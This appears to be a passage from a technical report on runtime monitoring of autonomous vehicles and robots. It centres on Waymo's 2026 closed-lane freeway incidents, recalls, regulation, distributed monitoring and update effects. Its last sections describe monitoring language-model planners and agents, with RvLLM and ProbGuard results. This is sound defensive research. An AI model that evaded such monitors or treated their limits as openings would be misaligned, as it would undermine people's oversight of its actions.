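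On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and continued through active construction. According to the filing, the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May but continued its service on surface streets.

These 13 entries are a minimum, because the committee also considered "other events" that the filing does not describe. Twelve of the 13 happened on just two days. If the entries had been independent and spread evenly over the 38 days, the chance of seven or more on a given day would be less than one in ten million. A common cause is much more likely. All the cars ran the same driving system, and several may have met the same closure, though that isn't in the filing. Human drivers make different mistakes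 at a badly marked closure, whereas a fleet can repeat one mistake until somebody intervenes. If the first car raised an alarm, the company could therefore route the next six elsewhere, provided it received the alarm in time.

### Who noticed, and how quickly

The June filing's account begins with the committee's meetings and does not identify who or what noticed any of the 13 entries. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an entry in May, when a couple's robotaxi sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Passengers and police evidently saw what was happening, but neither article establishes who first alerted Waymo.

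The diagnosis depends on whether a monitor in the car or a passenger raised the alarm. If a monitor reported the closure, the car's software had detected it and the fault lay in the response. If only a passenger noticed, the driving software and any monitor that relied on it may both have missed the closure. Other cars could then have entered closed lanes unnoticed while empty, and the 13 would include only the entries that people happened to see.

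The dates in the filing show how long each step took:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First Phoenix entry, 11 April | First committee meeting, 20 April | 9 |
| Five more Phoenix entries, 19 April | First committee meeting, 20 April | 1 |
| Bay Area entries, 18 May | Freeway restriction, 19 May | 1 |
| Bay Area entries, 18 May | Decision to recall, 8 June | 21 |
| Bay Area entries, 18 May | First cars receive new software, 16 June | 29 |
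| Bay Area entries, 18 May | All driverless cars have it, 29 June | 42 |

The nine days in the first row are the most troubling. If Waymo knew about the first entry into a construction zone at once, it had a week to prevent the next five. If it learned of that entry only after the others, its monitoring had missed a car driving through a construction zone. It isn't clear from the filing which happened.

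Waymo took a day to restrict its cars and six weeks to repair them. It could restrict them quickly because it owns the whole fleet and can change where the cars drive before anyone understands the fault. A carmaker that has sold its cars to thousands of owners has much less control.

### The June recall

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo reported the decision to the regulator on 12 June, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The recall covered all 3,871 of the company's cars that had its fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. Waymo put the share with the defect at 100%. Every car had the same software, whereas in an ordinary recall only some cars may contain the faulty part.

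The remedy included new software that recognized freeway construction zones better and gave them more priority relative to other hazards. The software also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in such a zone, and improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. The remedy also changed Waymo's operations to identify planned closures better and let remote staff do more if a car entered one.

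Slowing down helps even if the improved recognition misses the construction zone at the entrance, because the software may still detect the zone once the car is inside. This works like a fallback controller, though it relies on some of the same perception. The change in priorities needs more careful testing. If the software had steered between cones to avoid another hazard, making it avoid cones more strongly could make the car less likely to escape a real danger.

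Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last driverless cars received the software. The filing doesn't specify which cars returned first or whether they carried passengers. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow.

### Checking the repair

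The filing contains no test results and no criterion for returning to freeways. A suitable measure would be the number of closures the cars encounter, since miles driven on open freeway don't show how the software handles closures. Suppose the old software entered one in every 500 closures. To show with 95% confidence that the new software does better, the fleet would have to pass about 1,500 closures without entering any. At 100 closures a week, that would take 15 weeks. Waymo could get evidence sooner by replaying the recordings of the 13 entries and simulating variations of them, though these tests would mostly cover the kinds of closure it already knew about.

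Federal follow-up doesn't fill this gap. NHTSA's letter requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports were designed to track how many vehicles have received a remedy, which makes sense when owners have to bring their cars to a garage. By that measure, Waymo completed the recall on 29 June. This didn't show whether the remedy worked, but new entries in the autumn provided some evidence.

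### Eleven more entries

According to the filing for the November recall, as Wilkins quotes it, at least eight incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes coned off for construction. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the 11 events.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from freeways. The ban covers both the company's commercial and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited repeated entries into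 active construction zones "despite corrective actions and restrictions", and an incident, filmed by another driver, in which a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

The dates of the entries that led to the ban are unclear. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, whereas the recall filing gives 9 November for three cars. These could be two separate groups of cars, or one of the dates could be wrong. The difference matters because the software update, the second attempt at a repair, came between the two dates. By the filing's date, at least three entries happened after that update.

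By 17 November Waymo had paused freeway driving in all five areas with freeway service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This nationwide pause came only after weeks of incidents and a state ban, whereas in May the company had restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area entries. The DMV's reference to earlier restrictions shows that Waymo had already acted, but public accounts don't describe those restrictions or give their dates.

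Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, which includes cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no final remedy at the end of November, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The failure shows why a monitor sometimes needs memory. An instruction to stop remains in force until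 the officer gives another one, even if a truck hides the officer, but a rule that refers only to the gestures visible in the current image would treat the instruction as cancelled.

### Was it the same fault?

| | April, Phoenix | May, Bay Area | October and November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cars did | Drove past ramp-closure signs | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Entered closed lanes, at least three times past cones |
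| Waymo's explanation | Did not recognize the signs | Wrong priorities, an unrecognized construction zone, or both | Improper recognition and failure to avoid closed lanes |
| First response | Freeway restriction and better handling of planned closures | Freeway restriction and new software | New software, then a freeway pause after the state ban |

The cars broke the same rule, G(closed → ¬enter), each time, and poor recognition appears in all three explanations, so the autumn events at least repeated the earlier type of failure. They do not prove that the same programming error remained. A car can fail to recognize a closure because its cameras miss the cones, its software assigns detected cones to the wrong lane, or a map lists the lane as open. Each cause needs a different repair. Waymo left the space for the cause blank on the June form, and the form's description of the defect does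 not identify the component that failed.

Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. Its 2025 recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, covered software from the release of 20 August up to the release of 5 November that year. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, covering nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had deployed the remedy. The remedy therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the later period was longer and a growing fleet meets more buses. To measure any improvement, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the remedy.

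### A low crash rate and a repeated failure

Waymo's low overall crash rate is compatible with the closed-lane entries, because the published comparison leaves out freeways and the entries led to no reported collisions. Including them would also hardly change the rate. If each of the 24 entries had a 2% chance of injuring someone, together they would add about half an injury crash to a record of about 180, and the rate would stay at 0.67 per million miles.

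However, the danger falls mainly on the people working behind the cones. An accurate average over all road users can improve even as this small group faces a new hazard. The DMV could restrict freeway driving without disputing Waymo's crash rate, because the ban addressed the cars' behaviour in one situation.

Human drivers also enter closed lanes. Neither the filings nor the news reports give a rate per closure for human drivers, so they do not show whether Waymo's cars do this more often. But a company can correct a fault in every car at once, so it is reasonable to expect more of a fleet than of thousands of separate drivers after the first few incidents.

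### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the day before Waymo began returning to freeways, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The rules consist of two legal instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both rely on evidence gathered before a system's release and on continued checks afterwards.

The manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, the people and procedures it uses to find and control risks over the driving system's whole life. Auditors must examine it, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. At Waymo, the Field Safety Committee and the Safety Board would clearly be part of this system. An auditor could ask how a passenger's report reaches these two groups, who is allowed to stop freeway driving, and what evidence they require before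 it resumes.

The manufacturer also needs a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarizes the proposal for the technical regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world tests as evidence for the safety case. The safety case must cover the entire driving task. For a robotaxi that uses freeways, it would presumably include a claim that the car recognizes and avoids closed lanes. The Phoenix entries would have contradicted that claim, so the company would have had to change the car, narrow the conditions in which it drives, or produce a better argument.

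According to UN News, the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. That standard is arguably stricter than Waymo's benchmark of the average driver, and harder to measure. The manufacturer must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and its simulators must meet credibility criteria.

*In-service monitoring and reporting* is the duty to track a system's performance after release and report specified events to authorities. How much authorities learn depends on which events must be reported. A list limited to injuries would leave out all 24 closed-lane entries, while one that included serious traffic violations would cover them. If the reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns of an event, a company with poor monitoring gets more time. For the first Phoenix entry, the difference could have been as much as nine days. If the deadline is counted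 from the event itself, the company may miss it because it had no practical way of knowing about the event. An audit of the safety management system can help by examining how quickly the company discovers events as well as how quickly it reports them.

### What a recorder has to store

The rules also require a data storage system for automated driving, which keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight. The event data recorder in an ordinary car, by contrast, saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data when it detects a crash. A robotaxi that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything would not trigger it.

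A recorder for automated driving can log when the system was in control, when it requested help and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These entries can show whether a person or the software was driving, which matters for legal responsibility. To explain why seven cars drove between cones, engineers also need the camera images, the objects that the software detected, the lane it classified as closed and the software version. Storing all of this for every mile would take a lot of space and create a record of the faces and movements of passers-by.

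One solution is to store detailed data only around chosen triggers, such as hard braking or a request for remote help. But a car that doesn't recognize a road closure may drive through it smoothly, without triggering anything. Like a list of monitored rules, a trigger list depends on somebody foreseeing which events will matter. A passenger's complaint or a police report may arrive hours after the event, so the car has to keep detailed data for at least that long.

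### Adoption is not application

The June vote did not by itself impose new duties on a robotaxi company in Phoenix. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that lets participating countries approve vehicle types and recognize each other's approvals. These countries normally have six months to object to a new regulation. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries outside the 1958 system, such as the United States, Canada and China. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must begin its own process for putting it into national law, but it does not have to adopt the regulation. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, without distinguishing between the two regulations.

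Countries took different positions at a preparatory meeting in January 2026, according to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs. The United States planned to publish the draft technical regulation for public comment. American carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale, so a rule written for approval authorities would need changes to work there. China described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but does not issue approvals itself.

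Switzerland asked whether a competence requirement for approval authorities also applied to authorities that accept another country's approval, and the United Kingdom's representative answered that it applied only to those granting approval. A country could therefore have cars on its roads whose safety case its own officials never assessed. Reports from its own streets would be especially valuable, because the authority that approved the car may have no experience of local signs, weather or road works.

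### Crashes, defects and permits

In the United States, federal crash reporting and recalls are separate systems. NHTSA's reporting order, first issued in 2021 and relaxed in 2025, covers crashes in which the automation was on at the time or shortly before. Companies must report serious crashes within days and can report less serious ones monthly. A recall does not require a crash. A manufacturer must file a report within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. Waymo met that deadline in June, filing four days after its Safety Board's decision. But the deadline doesn't limit how long a company may take to decide, and Waymo's decision came 58 days after the first Phoenix entry.

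California regulates driverless cars through permits. Companies must report all collisions to the DMV, even minor ones, and the state has long required companies testing there to report disengagements. A state law that took effect in July 2026 also lets police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can restrict a permit before anyone has identified a defect, as it did with Waymo's on 11 November, eight days before the company filed its recall. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

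| Route | What starts it | How it applied to the closed-lane entries |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash order | A crash that meets the threshold | Did not apply to entries without a crash |
| Federal recall | The company decides that a safety defect exists | Produced a public account, after the company's decision |
| California permit | The DMV finds a hazard | Led to a freeway ban within the state |
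| UN in-service reporting | A listed occurrence, in a country that applies the rules | Did not apply to these cars in the United States |

Requiring reports only for crashes gives regulators a fairly clear definition and avoids many arguments about what counts as a near miss. But which errors they learn about then depends on luck. A car that drives through a construction zone between shifts generates no crash report, even though the same error an hour later could kill someone.

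### Burden, confidentiality and public access

Companies can reasonably object that lower thresholds produce many reports of little value. The IIHS researchers judged most of the crashes they examined too minor for a police report. Extending the rules to every hard stop would add far more reports. Staff who write them have less time to investigate serious incidents, and regulators may not have enough people to read them.

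Companies could automate most of the counting of traffic violations. Each month, a company could submit a table of the number of closures its cars encountered, the number they entered and the miles they drove, and write full accounts only of the entries. But if the counts came from the cars' own perception software, they would omit the most important failures, in which a car enters a closure that the software didn't detect.

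Road agencies could provide an independent check, because they record the place and time of many planned closures. An offline monitor could compare those records every night with a robotaxi company's position logs and flag any car whose path crossed a closed ramp. This would probably have caught the Phoenix entries, since those closures were planned. It would work less well for single-lane closures, because a position error of a few metres can make a car appear to be on the wrong side of the cones, and it would miss closures that no agency had recorded.

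Confidentiality is a more difficult problem because detailed reports can reveal how a company's software works, and precise locations and video can identify passengers and bystanders. Under the federal order, companies can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a crash report as confidential business information. Withholding them makes it harder for outsiders to judge what happened. The IIHS researchers needed written accounts to separate trivial crashes from serious ones, and Waymo's published mileage to compute rates. Regulators also need to be able to check a company's account against the original recordings. Cruise's early reports of its 2023 crash, for example, left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

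It seems reasonable to give regulators the video and sensor data while publishing the date, road type, what the car did, software version and the fleet's exposure. Competitors would learn little from knowing that a car passed some cones at night. But published counts can mislead if some companies look harder for violations than others. A company that checks every closure may report 20 entries while one that relies on complaints reports two, even if the second company's cars are worse. Each count would need a description of how the company searched, which the June filing does not provide for any of its 13 entries.

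## Distributed systems, changing software and language models

Ordinary monitoring assumes a single trace in a known order, a system that stays the same, and events that a program can recognize. Robots that work together break the first assumption, frequent software updates break the second, and planners built on language models break the third. The order of events can also be uncertain when a road agency's closure records are compared nightly with a robotaxi's position log, because the clocks on the two computers may disagree.

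### Two cars and 50 milliseconds

Suppose roadworks leave a single lane for traffic in both directions, and two robotaxis follow the rule that car B may enter only after car A has left. Car A records leaving at 10.000 seconds, and car B records entering at 10.030. According to these timestamps, B waited, but if B's clock is 40 milliseconds ahead of A's, B entered at 9.990 on A's clock, 10 milliseconds before A left.

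In *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024), Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues assume that any two clocks differ by less than a known bound, here 50 milliseconds. The order of events in different cars is certain only if their timestamps are at least that far apart. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible order satisfies the rule, "violated" if every possible order breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022) likewise describes a single distributed run as having a set of possible verdicts.

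A message between the cars can resolve this kind of "unknown". If A sends "clear" as it leaves, and B enters only after receiving it, then A left first, whatever the clocks show. Waiting doesn't help, because both events have already happened.

Clock differences also make computed distances less certain. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. If a monitor computes the gap between two such cars from the positions they report, the result must be at least 15.75 metres to guarantee that the true gap is at least 15 metres.

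The number of possible orders grows very quickly. If two cars each record ten events within the same 50 milliseconds, there are 184,756 ways to interleave them. A third car with ten events raises this to about 5.6 trillion. Exact monitors pass the problem to a constraint solver, which can be very slow. Bonakdarpour and colleagues instead work out which values each signal could have in each short stretch of time, then combine these values. If one car's speed could be 14 or 15 metres per second and another's 10 or 11, the difference must be between 3 and 5, so it stays below a limit of 6 whatever order the events happened in.

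Some of these combinations could never occur, so the method sometimes returns "unknown" where an exact monitor would reach a verdict. Its definite verdicts are always correct if the clock bound holds. In many of the experiments, which included drones keeping their distance from each other, it was up to a million times faster than the exact monitor. Engineers can run it first and use the exact monitor only on the cases where it returns "unknown".

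The 50-millisecond bound is an assumption. One robotics expert quoted earlier had seen clocks jump by large amounts while synchronizing, and even a definite verdict could be wrong during such a jump.

### Late and lost messages

A monitor can receive events out of order even when all clocks are perfect. Caldas and colleagues explain that ROS nodes exchange messages asynchronously through queues, even within a single robot. A monitor could hold messages back and sort them, but Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019) point out in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* that this can delay an alarm that the available messages already justify.

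Suppose a car reports its state every tenth of a second, and the report for 10.1 seconds is missing. The report for 10.2 shows the car entering a closed road. That breaks the closed-road rule whatever happened at 10.1, so a monitor can raise the alarm at once. A monitor that processes reports only in order has to wait for the missing one, or until a time limit expires if the network has lost it.

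Basin and colleagues use a logic with the values true, false and unknown. "False and unknown" is false, because one false condition makes the whole conjunction false, while "true and unknown" remains unknown. Later messages can change an unknown verdict to true or false but never reverse a definite one. If nothing fails and every message eventually arrives, the monitor eventually reports every violation that a monitor with perfect reception could report. If a message is permanently lost, the verdict may stay unknown. The prototype handled hundreds to thousands of out-of-order events per second, depending on the rule. It assumes the timestamps are correct, so in the single-lane example it would accept the order given by the timestamps 10.000 and 10.030 as the true order.

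A missing message can also help a monitor detect a fault. Bollig gives an example in which an observer cannot see a fault but normally sees a signal at every step. If the signal is missing at one step, the observer can infer the fault, provided it can tell that a signal was due. On an unreliable network, the signal may instead have been sent but lost. Numbering the messages helps, because a monitor that receives number 41 straight after number 39 can detect that number 40 is missing. The monitor also needs a regular "still here" message from each car to detect a loss at the end of a sequence.

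### One monitor or several

A central monitor collects events from every robot. This is simple, but it requires many messages, and all checking stops if the monitor fails. In decentralized monitoring, the robots share the checking.

*Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah, 2019) gives the example of a leading drone that must reach its destination and stay there until two followers have arrived. Each drone has a copy of the monitor's state machine and sends a message only when it needs to find out whether the machine has changed state. The leader arrives at 2.1 seconds, the first follower at 5.2 and the second at 9. The first follower's arrival triggers no message. When the second arrives, it sends a message to check whether the first is there too. The first follower passes the result to the leader, which confirms that it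 has itself stayed in place and reports that the rule is satisfied.

A central monitor could have reached the final verdict after one message from the last follower. The decentralized method needs two messages, one after the other, so its verdict can take about twice as long, but it generally sends fewer messages overall. In simulations with ten followers and the rule "at some moment everyone is at the destination", a central monitor needed 31 times as many messages on average. For the rule that the leader must wait, it needed only 2.2 times as many, and in the worst run the decentralized method sent more than twice as many messages as the central one. Many different events can break that rule, and the drones have to coordinate about each of them.

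These results assume that the drones share a clock and lose no messages. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) calls dependence on a shared clock a major shortcoming and considers a bounded difference between clocks more realistic for large systems.

Leucker avoids the clock problem by treating a run as a *partial order*, in which some events have a fixed order and others do not. Engineers list which actions are independent. If car A locking its doors is independent of car B switching on its lights, the monitor must give the same verdict whichever happens first. In the worst case, each extra level of nested "until" operators can add another exponential to the monitor's size, so no fixed tower of exponentials limits the size for all rules. The method also can't express a rule about the order of actions listed as independent. For the single-lane rule, leaving and entering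 must therefore be dependent, and the cars need something like the "clear" message to establish which happened first.

| | Communication | Delay | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central monitor with a clock bound | Every relevant change goes to one computer | Network delay plus the clock bound | Unknown if the verdict depends on the order of nearly simultaneous events |
| Decentralized monitor with a shared clock | Usually less, occasionally more | Several messages may have to travel in turn | Definite if the clocks agree and every message arrives |
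| Monitor over partial orders | Events, plus enough information to establish the order of dependent ones | No wait for clock differences, but the monitor may be too large to build | The same verdict for every order of independent events |

A fleet can combine these methods. Each car should check the closed-road rule itself, so that the check still works if the connection is lost. Only rules that involve several cars need shared monitoring, and only those cars have to take part.

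### What an update can invalidate

A software update can weaken a rule that nobody has edited. Suppose new perception software reports "lane closed" as a separate status from "closed". The monitor still checks G(closed → ¬enter), but it no longer detects cars that drive into coned-off lanes. Its verdict is still "not yet known", so nothing looks wrong. Engineers could detect the change by counting how often *closed* is true. If the fleet recorded 40 closures per thousand trips before the update and 12 afterwards on similar routes, the proposition's meaning has probably changed.

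Alarm thresholds also depend on the software. In the earlier SelfOracle example, a threshold of 0.056 for the image reconstruction error gave false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. If a change to the camera's image processing raises every error by a fifth, the same threshold gives false alarms on about 19%. If the change lowers every error by a fifth, the figure drops to about 0.4%, but the monitor will probably miss more unfamiliar scenes. Conformal bounds have the same weakness, so a new planner that drives differently requires new calibration runs.

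Retraining can make a network fail tests it used to pass, even when its average score improves. If the old network recognizes 950 of 1,000 recorded road closures and the retrained one recognizes 970, the retrained network may have gained 45 closures and lost 25 that the old one recognized. The totals don't show those 25 new failures, so engineers have to compare the results scene by scene.

Some components change without a software update. A self-adapting car, for example, might adjust the time gap it keeps behind the vehicle ahead according to traffic. If engineers have tested only gaps between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, a monitor should report any setting outside that range. The trace also has to record each change of setting, or engineers investigating a near miss may replay it with the wrong value.

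Updates also reach cars at different times. Waymo's June 2026 update took 13 days to reach all its driverless cars, so two versions were on the road together. A fleet-wide alarm rate from those days would mix the two versions, and analysts could separate them only if every trace included the car's software version.

### Choosing which checks to repeat

Repeating every test after every update is safest but may take too long. Engineers can instead record what each check depends on, including the nodes that produce its data, the code that computes its propositions, and the runs that set its threshold. When something changes, they follow the messages downstream from it and repeat every check they reach.

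| Change | Rules | Thresholds | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained camera network | Check that each proposition still has the same meaning | Recompute all that use the network's output | Repeat perception tests and all driving tests that use camera data |
| New route planner | Check those that read its commands | Recompute those based on forecasts of the car's motion | Repeat driving tests, but keep tests of perception on recorded images |
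| New map format | Check the code that reads closures | Recompute those that use map data | Repeat tests of routing and closures |
| New screen for passengers | No change | No change | Repeat only tests of the screen, if it shares no computer with the driving software |

The list saves little work when engineers retrain a network, because everything downstream of the network needs to be checked again. A programmer can often show that an edit affects only one function, but new training images of construction signs may change how the network responds to bicycles.

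The dependency list can also be wrong. A passenger screen may slow down the planner if the two share a processor, even though they exchange no messages. Engineers can test the list by repeating a random sample of the checks it marks as unaffected. If 59 randomly chosen checks all give the same result as before, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the "unaffected" checks have changed. Almost 50 of 1,000 such checks could still have changed, so tests based on past crashes and near misses should run after every update, whatever the list shows.

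It also helps to compare safety margins, not just passes and failures. A car that stopped 4 metres from an obstacle before an update and stops 30 centimetres away after it still passes, but it has lost nearly all of its safety margin.

### Language models as planners

A language model is a neural network that generates text. It can serve as a planner, which turns an instruction such as "prepare dinner" into steps, or as an agent, which also carries out those steps through tools or a robot's controls. Ferrando describes these models as unpredictable and "continually updated", with reasoning that outsiders cannot inspect. If a robot uses a model on another company's server, that company may change the model without the robot's maker knowing, and earlier tests of the robot may no longer be valid.

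In a vision paper with no experiments of its own, Ferrando proposes using runtime verification to guard language models. A simple filter can block forbidden words, while other monitors can check the output against rules for the task or predict whether the next steps are likely to be unsafe. Language models can also help people build monitors by translating requirements into formulas, suggesting what may happen next, or filling gaps in a trace. For example, a model trained on driving logs might infer that a car will probably brake when a pedestrian is near a crossing. Ferrando insists that constructing the monitor and enforcing its verdicts must remain formal, since the language model's suggestions can be wrong.

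Drafting formulas seems the safest of these uses, because engineers can check a draft before it affects a robot. For the earlier rule about locked doors, a program could find a trace that satisfies one of the two possible formulas but violates the other, such as one in which the car never parks. An engineer who can't read temporal logic can still decide whether that trace should be allowed.

### From words to events

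A planner for a robotaxi might write "pull in behind the truck and continue when the workers wave". A monitor for the closed-road rule must determine whether this plan includes the event *enter*. That depends on where the truck is parked, and the planner could word the same plan in many other ways. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by monitoring commands instead of sentences. If the planner can move the car only through a command with fixed fields for road and lane, the monitor can check those fields and ignore the wording. However, the monitor then can't detect the event until the planner issues the command.

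Open-ended tasks are also difficult because nobody can list all the ways to do them badly. "Find a good place to drop me off" rules out closed roads and railway crossings, but also deep puddles and the far side of a motorway from the hotel. Engineers can write rules against the worst outcomes, but these rules will not define a good place.

*RvLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rules formal and uses a language model to interpret the text. Experts write each rule and describe its terms in plain English. One rule for Singapore's railways is InRailway(x) → ¬ChewGum(x), where ChewGum(x) means that person x chews or tries to chew gum. The language model reads a story about a passenger, Alex, and marks each statement as true, false or unknown. An ordinary logic program then applies the rule and reports that Alex broke it. If the story doesn't mention whether another passenger is chewing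 gum, that statement stays unknown.

The logic program can also derive new statements and query the model about them. Suppose a model answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. Multiplying both numbers by 10 should preserve their order, so RvLLM queries the model about whether 151.2 is greater than 152. If the answer is no, the two answers contradict each other, and RvLLM has found an error without comparing the original numbers itself.

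For the railway task, a researcher spent three days turning 31 of 53 regulations into rules. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models on 304 short stories, 280 of which contained a violation. The table shows four of the models. The "With rules" results count an alarm from either the model's own judgement or RvLLM.

| Model | Violations found alone | Violations found with rules | False alarms alone | False alarms with rules | Average time |
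|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 nano | 12% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 1.8 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 87% | 0% | 17% | 2.7 s |
| GPT 4.1 | 58% | 81% | 4% | 9% | 3.1 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 94% | 13% | 17% | 15.8 s |

Combining two sources of alarms can never reduce the number of violations found or the number of false alarms, so part of this pattern follows from the method of counting, but the gains are still large. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because there were only 24 safe stories, so each false alarm adds about 4 percentage points. The models tested are also far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

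The number of errors RvLLM catches depends on the model that interprets the text as well as on the rules. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used rules of algebra to check worked solutions to school inequality problems. One small model had solved 23 of the 40 problems incorrectly. With the same rules, RvLLM caught 12 of these errors when DeepSeek-V3 interpreted the solutions but only 5 when a smaller model did.

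### Predicting what an agent will do

A rule checker that examines one action at a time may react too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a tool, formerly called Pro2Guard, that estimates the probability of a future violation. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

The tool reduces the robot's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "stove on" and "in the kitchen". It counts how often each situation follows another in recorded runs and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one. Suppose that when the robot is away and the stove is on, it returns and turns the stove off in 20% of steps, exceeds the time limit in 5%, and otherwise stays away. The chance of an eventual violation is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. If the engineers require a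 90% chance of staying safe, the monitor intervenes.

Wang and Wei tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions and let it reconsider.

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
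| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor prevented almost all unsafe behaviour, but in at least 86% of tasks the agent neither broke a safety rule nor finished the job. Warning the agent left it far more useful, though one run in seven was still unsafe. A warning works only if the same language model responds sensibly, so it does not replace a trusted fallback.

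The researchers also tried the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that uses neural networks and hand-written code but no language model. They used seven scenarios that ended in a collision or traffic violation, and measured false alarms on separate safe runs.

| Required chance of staying safe | Safe runs with a false alarm | Median warning | Range of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 6.2 s | 0.01 to 15.8 s |
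| 50% | 75% | 9.3 s | 0.01 to 23.0 s |
| 70% | 100% | 15.8 s | 0.8 to 38.7 s |

The paper's longest warning, 38.7 seconds, comes from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe run. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings gave less than a second's notice. One of these, at 0.01 seconds, would have been useless because each check took about 0.1 seconds.

Wang and Wei built each model from only 30 recorded runs. They calculated that estimating the driving probabilities to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs. For the household agent, they calculated the probabilities in advance and stored them in a table, which cut the checking time from 430 milliseconds to less than 50. This works only while the agent's behavior stays the same. An agent with a new language model may leave the kitchen more often, and the monitor would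 keep using the old probabilities until engineers recorded new runs.

### Can a language model be the monitor?

Asking a language model directly whether the plan is safe would be much easier. The railway experiment tested this by also having each model judge the stories without RvLLM. The 13 models found between 12% and 78% of the violations. Current models would presumably do better, but a monitor needs more than accuracy.

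False alarms matter more on the road than they did in the experiment, where 92% of the stories contained a violation. If only one plan in 10,000 broke a rule, about one alarm in 1,700 would be real at DeepSeek-V3's error rates. Speed is another obstacle, because a car at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres in the three seconds that a typical railway check took. For tasks with strict deadlines, Ferrando suggests using smaller models or making predictions in advance.

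Unlike a formal monitor's verdict of "violated", a language model's verdict of "unsafe" has no exact definition, and rewording the plan may change it. If the planner and the monitor use the same model, both may misinterpret the same sentence, so their agreement, like that of two monitors sharing a camera, is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

However, language models can notice problems nobody has written a rule for, such as a plan to wait on tram tracks. This makes them more suitable for reviewing recorded plans, where a false alarm takes a few moments of someone's time instead of causing an emergency stop. Even so, at the 4.3% false-alarm rate of GPT 4.1 on its own, a fleet with 10,000 plans a day would produce about 430 false alarms a day, which would take just over seven hours to review at a minute each. When a reviewer confirms a real problem, engineers can write a rule for it and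 have an ordinary monitor check that rule on every later trip.
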